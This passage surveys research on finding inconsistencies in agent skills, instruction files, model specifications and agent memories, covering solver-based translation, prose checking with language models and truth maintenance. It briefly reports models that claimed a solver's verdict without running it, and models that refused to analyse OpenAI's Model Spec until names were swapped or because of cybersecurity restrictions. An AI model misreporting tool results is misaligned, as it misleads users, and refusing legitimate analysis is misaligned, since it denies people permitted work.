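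An adapted version of SkillScope flagged only three of the 500 public skills, two of them correctly, although the original had a recall of 96.5% in its own evaluation. SkillScope looks for undeclared security behaviour, and only 41 of the benchmark's 442 faults involved undeclared behaviour of any kind. The rest were unimplemented features and conflicts. A checker's recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluation defined a fault.

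### Which inconsistencies affect a run

Suwa and colleagues did not report whether any fault in ONCOCIN would have changed a patient's treatment. Fan and colleagues investigated the equivalent question for skills. They first audited 488 skills from GitHub and 87 from SkillsBench, using four conventional checks and five based on language models. After manual review, they confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, with at least one in about two-thirds of the skills:

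| Location of the inconsistency | Example | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and code | The code lacks a documented feature | 434 |
| Skill and environment | The skill relies on a web address that no longer works | 391 |
| Different parts of the documentation | Two passages define the same term differently | 357 |

The most common type, with 323 findings, was documentation describing something the code did not do. Fan and colleagues mostly left out undocumented features, which they considered usually harmless.

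They then chose 49 inconsistencies from the GitHub skills and built a task around each one, so that the most direct solution would run into it. They also repaired each skill with the smallest edit they could. Three models attempted every task three times without the skill, three times with the original and three times with the repaired version. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by the share of checks it passed.

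| Model | Score without skill | Score with original | Score with repaired version | Runs that followed the inconsistency into failure | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 of 147 | 40 of 147 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 of 147 | 33 of 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 of 147 | 82 of 147 |

Even the flawed skills raised scores by about 0.2. Repairing them helped Haiku much more than DeepSeek, whose score did not change on 30 of the 49 tasks. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the difference came from what they did afterwards. Fan and colleagues counted a run as following the inconsistency into failure if it failed a relevant check that the matching run with the repaired skill passed. They counted a run as recovered if the agent acted on the inconsistency but still passed the relevant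 checks.

These results partly quantify the old distinction between an anomaly and an error. The same inconsistency can be harmless for one model and an error for another, so switching to a cheaper model could turn an anomaly into an error even if nobody edits the skill. The rates apply only to these tasks, which Fan and colleagues designed to expose the faults. In ordinary use, an agent may never reach the faulty part of a skill.

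The type of inconsistency also mattered. Documented features that the code lacked accounted for 41 of the 97 failures. When the documentation and code contradicted each other, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests different priorities from ONCOCIN's, where conflict was the only fault certain to be an error. An agent that reads two contradictory statements can investigate, but it may have no reason to doubt a documented feature until it tries to use it.

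In 28 of the 441 pairs of runs, the agent failed more of the relevant checks with the repaired skill than with the original. Chance may explain some of these cases, but they were concentrated in a few tasks, so removing one inconsistency may sometimes have caused another problem.

A raw count of defects is a poor guide to what needs fixing because it includes minor ones. Zhang and colleagues detected at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 public skills. One of the most common, found in 44.3% of them, was a heading that repeated the skill's name.

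### Smells in instruction files

Software engineers use "smell" for a pattern that suggests poor quality, much as the verification literature uses "anomaly". In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) drew six instruction-file smells from 14 online articles and looked for them in 100 popular projects, using one AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file from each.

| Smell | Method of detection | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
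|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage: style rules that a linter, a program that checks code, normally enforces | language model | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat: 200 lines or more | line count | 42 | – |
| Skill leakage: instructions for occasional tasks, which belong in a skill | language model | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | language model | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization: no edits since someone created the file | edit history | 24 | – |
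| Blind reference: a pointer to a document without an explanation of its purpose | language model | 16 | 14 |

Only nine files had none of these smells.

To find conflicts, the researchers gave a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a definition of the smell with examples of real and false conflicts, and asked it to return the contradictory instructions. One researcher reviewed all 28 results and found that 12 were false alarms, the highest share for any smell. The researcher reviewed only what the model had flagged, so the number of conflicts the model missed is unknown.

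In one confirmed conflict, the file for a project called Inkline lists `packages/ui/components` as the location for components, then gives `packages/components` as the place where the agent should create new ones. ONCOCIN's checker could have found this conflict if "location of a new component" had been a parameter with one permitted value. Thirteen of the 16 files with confirmed conflicts had at least 200 lines, which fits the old observation that contradictions are easy to overlook when the entries are far apart.

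The evidence that these smells do harm is weaker than the evidence that they are common. The 200-line limit comes from Anthropic's advice, but McMillan found that length had no measurable effect on adherence in files of up to 500 lines. A file that nobody has edited may still be correct, although all 24 projects with this smell had changed their code since creating the file. For lint leakage, the model received only the instruction file, so it could not check whether the project used a linter.

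### When the missing part is in another file

Checking one file can also miss conflicts with another. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories have an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. Of the 2,388 with both, most use one file to point to the other, but 598 keep separate content in each.

Reading only part of a system can cause false alarms as well. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) tested a linter for agents built with frameworks such as CrewAI and AutoGen. Developers describe these agents partly in configuration files, with fields for the model, its instructions, its tools and the maximum number of steps. The linter translates each file into a version of the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions, and derives its checks from the notation's meaning. For example, it checks that an agent that works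 in a loop has a way to stop, and that a router, which passes each request to one of several agents, has a default for requests that fit none of them. A router without a default has a gap like those in ONCOCIN's tables.

The linter reported at least one error in 786 of 835 real configurations (94.1%). In a controlled test, it found all 42 faults that Liu had inserted and raised no false alarms on ten sound configurations. But when Liu checked 50 error reports from real projects by hand, 23 (46%) were false because the item reported missing was in the project's Python code or environment settings. Reports of missing instructions were the least reliable, with only 11 of 28 correct.

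Liu then extended the linter to read the Python code as well. In the sample of 50 reports, this removed 22 of the 23 false reports and raised precision from 54% to 96%. In a larger sample of 175 reports, precision rose from 51% to 100%, but the linter no longer reported one genuine fault. The larger sample included CrewAI, whose developers normally define tools in Python, while the sample of 50 did not. Only 5% of the reports about CrewAI were correct when the linter read the configuration files alone.

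A checker that reads only some of the files can wrongly report an item as missing, because another file may supply it. SkillConsist therefore completes its search before reporting that something is missing. When Meng and colleagues removed that safeguard, false reports rose from 278 to 5,039. Boeing's analysts did not have this problem when they checked only some of their rules with KB-Reducer3, because adding rules does not remove a contradiction between existing ones.

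In prose, an exception in another file may resolve even a contradiction. A checker for Claude Code's instructions would therefore have to read every CLAUDE.md file the agent loads, not just the edited one.

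## Should written rules be translated into logic or checked in prose by a model?

Once a checker has gathered every instruction an agent will read, it has to determine whether any of them conflict. A language model can translate the instructions into logical formulas, which a solver then tests for contradictions, or it can look for conflicts in the original prose. The solver's reasoning is reliable, but the formulas may not mean what the instructions mean. A model that checks the prose works from the original wording, but it can't prove that its conclusions are correct.

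### What a solver does

Suppose a shop's agent has two instructions about refunds. Refunds of up to $100 do not need a manager's approval, and refunds of more than $50 do. With r for the amount and a for "needs approval", they become:

```
1  if r ≤ 100, then not a
2  if r > 50,  then a
```

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. If it finds some, it returns "satisfiable" and can show them. If it proves that none exist, it returns "unsatisfiable". Most of the work below uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which also handles numbers.

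Given only the two refund rules, the solver would return "satisfiable", because a $30 refund without approval breaks neither. To find the conflict, a checker has to test whether both conditions can hold at once and, if so, whether both rules can be true in that case. For the first test, the solver might return r = 75. The two rules cannot both be true when r is 75, because a would have to be both true and false. The same happens for every refund above $50 and up to $100.

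A solver can follow chains of rules without building the labels that KB-Reducer needed, and it handles simple arithmetic exactly. It may return "unknown" on harder formulas.

### A valid proof about the wrong rule

If the translator writes r > 500 instead of r > 50, the solver will produce a valid proof that no refund falls under both rules, even though the written instructions conflict.

Most translation errors are harder to spot than an extra zero. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists dropped or inverted negations, confusion between "all" and "some", and clauses with no basis in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found invented assumptions in translations of legal texts, such as obligations absent from the source. Some models also reported a solver's verdict without running the solver, and the real verdict was different. A checker should therefore run the solver itself instead of relying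 on the model's account.

Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one, and the two readings need different formulas. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats non-equivalent translations of one requirement as a sign that the requirement may be ambiguous, so its author can reword it.

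### Translating a rule there and back

One way to check a rule's translation into logic is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model turn a rule into a formula, turn the formula back into English, and turn that English into a second formula. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent by looking for a case in which one is true and the other false.

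They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the subject. When a rule failed, the model identified the earliest faulty step and redid it, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 78.9% and 85.7%. GPT-5.2 nearly always identified the first step as the faulty one. When Claude diagnosed the failures and GPT-5.2 still did the translations and repairs, 90.7% of the traffic rules and 94.7% of the wildlife rules passed.

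A translation can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose a law requires hunters to carry a licence and a tag, and the first formula leaves out the tag. The English version of that formula won't mention a tag, so the second formula will omit it too, and the solver will confirm that the two formulas match. Making the later steps more accurate makes them more likely to reproduce the mistake, because they work from the first formula rather than the original rule.

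The test still provides some evidence, perhaps because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. A separate language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation and judged them unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the solver's test as for rules that passed. One of the researchers also judged 25 of the first formulas without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor errors. In this small sample, then, most of the rules that failed had a faithful first formula and changed meaning at a later step.

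None of the repair methods could fix 26 of the rules. Some needed a concept missing from the agreed vocabulary, or had nested conditions. Others contained a numeric limit that depended on a second value, and the translation often lost the dependency. The back-translation also tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed the exception's meaning.

Translating the original text twice, separately, avoids the blind spot of the round trip. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates two formal versions of the same procedure manual: a model of how the procedure works and a list of checks for a particular task. A solver then looks for sequences of actions that one version allows and the other forbids. But language models produce both versions, so they could still share a misreading.

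Clark and Katz obtain the second version without a language model. A program based on a hand-built English grammar derives the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the translation matches any of them. The verdicts were almost always right, but the program gives none when it can't fully analyse a sentence. This may happen more often with real instructions, because three of the four test collections consist of simple, artificially generated sentences.

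### Results from a commercial service

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks. It translates a company's policy document into rules for an SMT solver, then uses the rules to check a chatbot's answers. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, illustrate it with a park's admission fees:

- Admission in the low season costs $37.50.
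- Seniors get 40% off, or at most 25% if they pay partly with credits.
- A discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60. Credits come in fives and can cover up to half of the admission.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 can get in, but only by using credits. Without credits, admission costs (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75 with tax. With credits, the price before tax is higher, at 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of it and cost only $9. The visitor therefore spends 9 + 23.125 = $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The solver found this way to pay, while two Claude models from 2025 wrongly accepted a chatbot's answer that $35.40 was not enough.

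The service also has a linter that checks the translated rules for contradictions, unused variables and groups of rules that have no variables in common, much as CHECK and COVER looked for conflicts and unused conclusions. AWS warns that when rules conflict, the service returns "impossible" for every request. By the paper's definition, however, the refund rules would produce this result only for refunds in the range where they contradict each other.

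To evaluate the checking of answers, An and colleagues used 1,689 examples, of which 1,131 were valid. In the strictest setting, the service approved an answer only if three separate translations agreed. The table compares this with a single translation and with a language model that judged the answers directly:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that were correct |
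|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 94.4% |
| One translation | 317 of 1,131 | 27 of 558 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 of 1,131 | 49 of 558 | 92.7% |

The paper's main figure is 99.4% "soundness", meaning the service wrongly approved only 0.6% of all answers. But a service that approved nothing would score 100%. In the strictest setting, this service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and its approvals were only slightly more reliable than the language model's. That may suit a bank that can send every unapproved answer to a person. The figures do not measure how well the linter finds faults in a policy.

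The solver's verdict covers only what the translation captured. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may call the claim valid, though it will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends first rewriting narrative documents as explicit if-then rules, and says ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones.

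### Defaults and exceptions

Exceptions are awkward for an SMT solver even when the translator interprets them correctly. Suppose the website team from the earlier example changes `publish-release` to "run the tests before publishing, unless the site is down". A change is ready, and nobody has mentioned an outage. A person would run the tests first, but an SMT solver can't conclude that the tests are required, because nothing in its input rules out an outage.

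Answer-set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming with a "not" that means "nothing shows that". In simplified notation, the rule becomes:

```
tests_first  if  change_ready  and  not site_down
```

If the only fact is `change_ready`, the program derives `tests_first`. If someone adds `site_down`, the program no longer derives `tests_first`. ONCOCIN's default rules had a similar effect, but KB-Reducer could not represent them.

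Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five language models translate the same problems for both kinds of solver and revise their programs after seeing the output. The average scores were:

| Type of problem | ASP | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults and exceptions: does the conclusion hold in every consistent outcome? | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Defaults and exceptions: does it hold in at least one? | 84.3% | 35.0% |
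| Contradictory rules with stated priorities | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| Very large logic-grid puzzles | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| Planning with disguised instructions | 53.2% | 60.6% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the tests in the first two rows. On the first test, the SMT version returned "unknown" for 94.5% of the problems. SMT did better on the puzzles and the planning, probably because the models' training data contained more SMT code. Giving the models a short guide to ASP raised the ASP scores on the puzzles and the planning to 71.3% and 72.6%.

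SMT solvers can still be used for exceptions, despite the gap. A translator can state outright that the site is up, or that every exception is false unless someone reports it. The models in this comparison had no instructions to add such statements, and someone would have to add them for every exception in a skill library.

Feedback from the solver fixes syntax errors much better than errors in meaning. On three sets of puzzles, revision cut the number of ASP programs that failed to run from 360 to 18. But the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127, because programs that no longer crashed still had other mistakes. The models also decided when to accept a result, and between 5% and 37% of the results they accepted were wrong, depending on the model.

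### Rules compiled for an in-car agent

A translated rule can also control what an agent does. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a checker for a voice assistant in a simulated car. One of the assistant's instructions is to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model compiles this once into a form that a program can apply:

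```
when:     the air conditioning is turned on
read:     the position of each window
if:       a position is greater than 20
require:  close that window
```

Before the assistant acts, the program compares its planned actions with the rules. Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the assistant plans only to turn on the air conditioning. The program works out that the first two windows must close and returns commands to close them, which the assistant can add to its plan. The program also simulates the plan, so if the assistant plans to open every window halfway and turn on the air conditioning, it returns commands to close all four again.

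The compiler checks that the car can carry out each required command. This doesn't show that the threshold is right, since a rule with 2 instead of 20 would produce equally valid commands.

Twenty-five deterministic checks, which the researchers call gates, surround these rules. One blocks any identifier, such as a destination code, that has not appeared in an earlier result. Others check that the user agreed to an action that needs consent, or that the assistant did what it claims to have done. A language model reviews the less certain warnings but can't overrule the definite ones.

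On 30 unseen tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the system succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded at least once on 24, compared with 20. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on tasks where the assistant had to admit that it could not do something, but in only 50% on ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. The checks also increased the time per turn from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds, which is a long wait for a driver.

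### Checking the rules in prose

Rules that call for judgement, such as when to ask a question, lose the most when translated into logic. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that formal languages blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Their system, VeriSpec, therefore keeps rules in prose and has a language model check them. They applied it to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company's models should behave.

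VeriSpec first divides the document into rules. Each has a label, an authority level, a precondition that determines when it applies, and a postcondition that the response must satisfy. Two of them, slightly reworded, are:

```
92bt  authority:      user
      precondition:   the task is to transform a text
      postcondition:  leave alone whatever nobody asked to change

e9ny  authority:      user
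      precondition:   the response contains code for practical use
      postcondition:  the code should typically run without syntax errors
```

VeriSpec also attaches the context needed to interpret each rule, such as examples, definitions and exceptions from elsewhere in the document. Without this context, the model would report conflicts that the document already resolves.

The Model Spec produced 405 rules, which form 81,810 pairs. The document has five authority levels, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so VeriSpec compares only rules at the same level. This leaves 27,589 pairs. VeriSpec then groups the rules by topic, placing some under several topics, and merges small related groups. This produced 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, and the model examined each group as a whole. The two rules above come from different sections and concern different topics, so a strict division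 by section or topic might have separated them.

### What counts as a conflict

Xie and colleagues define two rules, i and j, as inconsistent if there is a situation s that meets all of these conditions:

```
A_i = A_j                      the rules have the same authority
P_i(s, C) and P_j(s, C)        both preconditions hold in s
UNSAT(Q_i(s, C), Q_j(s, C))    no response satisfies both postconditions
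```

C is the combined context of the two rules. Like the solver's test of the refund rules, the definition requires finding a case in which both rules apply and showing that they cannot both be satisfied. But here a language model decides whether each condition is met, including the one labelled UNSAT.

The model may report a conflict only if it describes a concrete situation, explains why both rules apply and shows that the context does not resolve the conflict. For the two rules above, the situation is a user who supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. The code will not run with the error left in, but correcting it changes something the user did not ask to have changed. Pointing out the error is not possible either, because the user wants only code. The document does not specify which rule takes priority.

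Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times, or 160 requests in all, and produced 13 distinct candidates. Two reviewers confirmed five of them, a precision of 38.5%. The table compares VeriSpec with simpler methods that used the same model:

| Method | Candidates | Confirmed | Precision | Cost per confirmed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | – |
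| Rules grouped by section, evidence required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, no evidence required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $11.12 |

Asking a model to find conflicts in the whole document failed completely. The model often flagged two passages that seemed to conflict but missed a nearby exception that resolved the conflict. The groups helped it find conflicts between distant rules, and requiring evidence removed most of the false alarms. The costs exclude the reviewers' time, and including it would make the method with 221 candidates look much worse.

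Even the confirmed conflicts are debatable. The word "typically" in the rule about code arguably leaves room for an exception when the user supplied the error. In another confirmed case, a mother describes putting her child at risk and then asks for reassurance that she is not a bad mother. Under one rule, the model *may* be polite to avoid worsening a person's self-image, and another rule forbids flattery. A model that withheld the reassurance would break neither rule, so the case does not seem to meet the formal definition of a conflict. The document may still need clarifying. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions.

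Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed, because no complete list exists to compare its results with. The number of distinct candidates levelled off at the fifth pass, but that was the last, so a sixth might have found more. VeriSpec can't find a conflict between rules that never share a group, and its definition of a conflict excludes those that arise only among three or more rules.

A model may also refuse to do the checking. Some models would not analyse the document in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its products with invented ones. Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of the requests because of its restrictions on cybersecurity content.

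To use VeriSpec on a skill library, a team would have to assign authority levels to the rules. The Model Spec already has such levels, which settle many conflicts in advance, but Hong and colleagues found hardly any skills with a section on priority. Without agreed levels, the checker would have to compare many more rules and would probably report more conflicts.

### Choosing a route for each rule

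Numeric limits and permissions are the best candidates for translation into logic because they use few concepts, each with clear values, and a person can compare a short formula with the original sentence. Models are also least dependable at reading these rules. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explained access policies fluently but could not determine precisely what the policies allowed. Their tool computes the permitted requests with a formal method, has a language model simplify the description, and rejects any simplification that differs too much from the formal result. When people reviewed changes to such policies, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

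Another advantage of translating permissions is that a program can then enforce them. AWS offers a tool that turns plain-English permissions for agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. The tool then looks for permissions that are too broad or too narrow, and for conditions that can never hold, which KB-Reducer also detected. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's general instructions and tool descriptions. A deterministic program checks each translation for syntax errors and contradictions, and the language model revises it until it passes.

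Translating a rule about tone into logic helps much less. To reason about "be polite, but do not flatter", a solver would need a variable for whether a reply is flattering. The logic would be trivial, and a model would still have to make the difficult judgement of how to set that variable. Such rules are better left in prose, with a requirement like VeriSpec's that every reported conflict include a situation a person can examine.

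Many instructions combine the two types. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above $50 unless the item arrived damaged. A program should compare the amounts, but a model has to read the customer's message to find out whether the item arrived damaged. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) divides the review of confidentiality agreements this way. The system turns a company's policy into formal rules and a list of small questions about the contract. A language model answers the questions from the relevant passages, and a program applies the rules to the answers. If the shop did the same and a refund went wrong, a reviewer could see whether the model had misread the message or the rule was wrong.

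## Can memories be withdrawn when what they rest on changes?

A search for contradictions misses many memories that have gone out of date. Suppose an agent has stored that a user lives in Leeds, along with a gym, a local restaurant and a bus route to the office. The user then mentions a new flat in York. A checker can find the conflict between the two addresses if it encodes the rule that a person has one home, just as ONCOCIN's checker encoded the rule that a drug has one dose. But "take the number 6 bus to work" does not contradict living in York. The agent inferred that route from the old address, and the route stays in the store after the address changes.

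To find such leftovers, a program needs to know why each memory is there.

### Keeping the reasons

Jon Doyle developed a method for withdrawing conclusions when the beliefs behind them change in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT, as McAllester recounts in *Truth Maintenance* (1990). He published it as an article in 1979. A truth maintenance system runs alongside a program that draws conclusions. For each conclusion, it records a justification listing the beliefs that led to it. A belief is "in" (believed) if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. A justification can also list beliefs that must be out, so the program can draw conclusions that hold "unless there is evidence to the contrary".

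The agent's memories might have these justifications:

```
Told by the user: home in Leeds, office in Leeds, vegetarian

J1  home in Leeds and office in Leeds  ->  commute: number 6 bus
J2  home in Leeds                      ->  gym: Wharf Street
J3  office in Leeds                    ->  gym: Wharf Street
J4  home in Leeds and vegetarian       ->  restaurant: Green Door
J5  restaurant: Green Door             ->  plan: birthday dinner there
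```

The gym has two justifications because it is close to both the flat and the office. When the user moves to York but keeps the job in Leeds, the system marks "home in Leeds" as out and follows the justifications that include it:

| Memory | What happens to its justifications | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | J1 fails | out |
| Gym | J2 fails, J3 still holds | in |
| Restaurant | J4 fails | out |
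| Birthday dinner | J5 fails because the restaurant is out | out |
| Vegetarian | the user said so | in |

The birthday dinner is marked "out" even though J5 does not mention the user's home. An "out" belief lacks support but is not necessarily false, so the agent may reconsider the dinner and choose the same restaurant again. The system also keeps the failed justifications, so if the user moves back to Leeds, it can restore the bus, the restaurant and the dinner without deriving them again.

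Circular justifications can cause problems here, as they did in rule bases. Suppose the agent had also noted that the Green Door is a good choice because the birthday dinner is there. After the move, the memories about the restaurant and the dinner would each still be justified, but only by the other. A truth maintenance system therefore accepts a justification only if it leads back to something outside the loop. It takes the user's own statements as given, so it cannot detect a false or planted memory.

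### Two addresses at once

A system of Doyle's kind holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To find out what would follow from a move the user is only considering, it would have to change the address, update everything and then change it back. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, the idea that Ginsberg later used in KB-Reducer. With L for a home in Leeds, Y for a home in York, O for the office and V for vegetarian, the labels are:

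```
commute: number 6 bus           {L, O}
gym: Wharf Street               {L} or {O}
restaurant and birthday dinner  {L, V}
cannot hold together            {L, Y}
```

A belief holds in a situation if the situation contains one of its sets. After the move the situation is {Y, O, V}. It contains {O}, so the belief about the gym still holds. It contains neither {L, O} nor {L, V}, so beliefs that rest only on those sets no longer hold. The agent could run the same test before the user decides whether to move.

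The labels also let a program work with contradictory information. If two notes disagree about the address, the contradiction affects only conclusions that depend on both L and Y. De Kleer needed this for programs that look for faults in electronic circuits, because such programs have to compare incompatible assumptions about which part has failed. But labels can become very long, as they did in KB-Reducer.

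Philosophers and logicians approached the problem differently. The AGM theory of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, sets conditions that any rational change of belief should satisfy. Its guiding principle is minimal change, or giving up no more than the new information requires. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that the theory distinguishes revision from contraction, which removes a belief without asserting its negation. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) treats AGM and truth maintenance as separate literatures.

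Minimal change keeps the memories of the gym and the vegetarian diet, but it gives no reason to drop the bus route, which is logically compatible with living in York. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) reports a related criticism, that the theory does not distinguish derived beliefs from other beliefs. Another criticism is that the theory always accepts new information, so an agent following it would record that the user had moved to York even if the user was joking.

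### Do models notice the change?

An agent might not need recorded reasons if its model could work out the consequences of a change by itself. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "implicit conflicts", in which a new statement invalidates an earlier belief without denying it. In half of the conflicts, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

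The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which a language model generated and human experts reviewed and edited. Each pair of statements sits in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all. Three questions follow each scenario, 1,200 altogether. For the cyclist, they would be:

- **Recognition.** Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **False premise.** Since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bike?
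- **Action.** What would be a good commute plan for this week?

In each cell below, the first figure is for conflicts about the same fact and the second is for conflicts between linked facts. The last three systems use GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognition | False premise | Action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
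| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, the study's prototype | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but it answered most questions that assumed the belief as if it were still true. That is a serious weakness, because users seldom ask whether a memory is still valid. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, the user mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot, and the answer marked correct is that they no longer live in Portland, though they might have been on holiday.

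LightMem's records show that it found the old memory in 60.5% of cases when new information arrived, but it classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store. Even when it later retrieved the new information, it failed 99% of the questions with a false premise.

When new information arrives, CUPMem decides whether old memories still hold, instead of waiting for a question. It files memories by subject. After a change, a model lists other subjects the change could affect, such as commuting after a move. It then decides whether to keep each memory under those subjects, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On the third, CUPMem did worse than Gemini, so marking the old commute as stale did not reliably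 produce a suitable new plan.

### The old value beside the new one

LightMem kept both versions, and an old version can do harm even when the model also has the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with a task from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). The model receives numbered facts and a rule that a higher number means a newer fact. If one fact names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the correct answer under the rule is Kyd.

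For each of 74 questions, the researchers prepared two sets of four facts. One set had the newest fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly with the first set but only 44.6% with the second. The larger and newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 errors across the two models, the model gave the outdated value.

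With a history of 455 facts, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the program retrieved up to 512 tokens of facts instead of 64, even though the retrieved facts always included the newest one.

The experiment tested only two small models from one family, and the outdated values are often true in the real world, so the models may have been drawing on their training. Training would rarely favor an agent's outdated memories about a user over a correction. Still, the experiment supports removing withdrawn memories from what the model reads, or at least marking them clearly, instead of only adding the correction.

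A program could do the removing by a fixed rule, such as "the newest value wins". Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested such a rule on the same task. An earlier version of their paper had the title *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but the revised results support that advice only weakly. They compared three arrangements, all with GPT-4o-mini and the same retrieved facts:

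| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the facts and answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then a program picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Using a program to pick the newest fact added only 2.0 of the 10.8 points. Most of the improvement came with listing the matching facts in a separate step, although the direct arrangement also had a different prompt and more random output. Once the model had a short list, it could usually find the highest number. But the program makes the same choice every time, and a developer can test it and inspect its decisions.

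The rule works only for questions about the current value. On 45 questions from a benchmark of ordinary conversations, the arrangement with the program got 26 right and the direct arrangement got 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the questions only the direct arrangement got right, one asked for the previous value and another required combining information over a period.

The rule also needs reliable dates. When two reports disagree and nothing indicates which is newer, keeping the last one to arrive is right only by chance, as *MoM* (2026) points out. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a program for stores shared by several agents that uses a fixed rule to leave such cases undecided. It made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites than keeping the last entry on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another, but it decided fewer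 cases.

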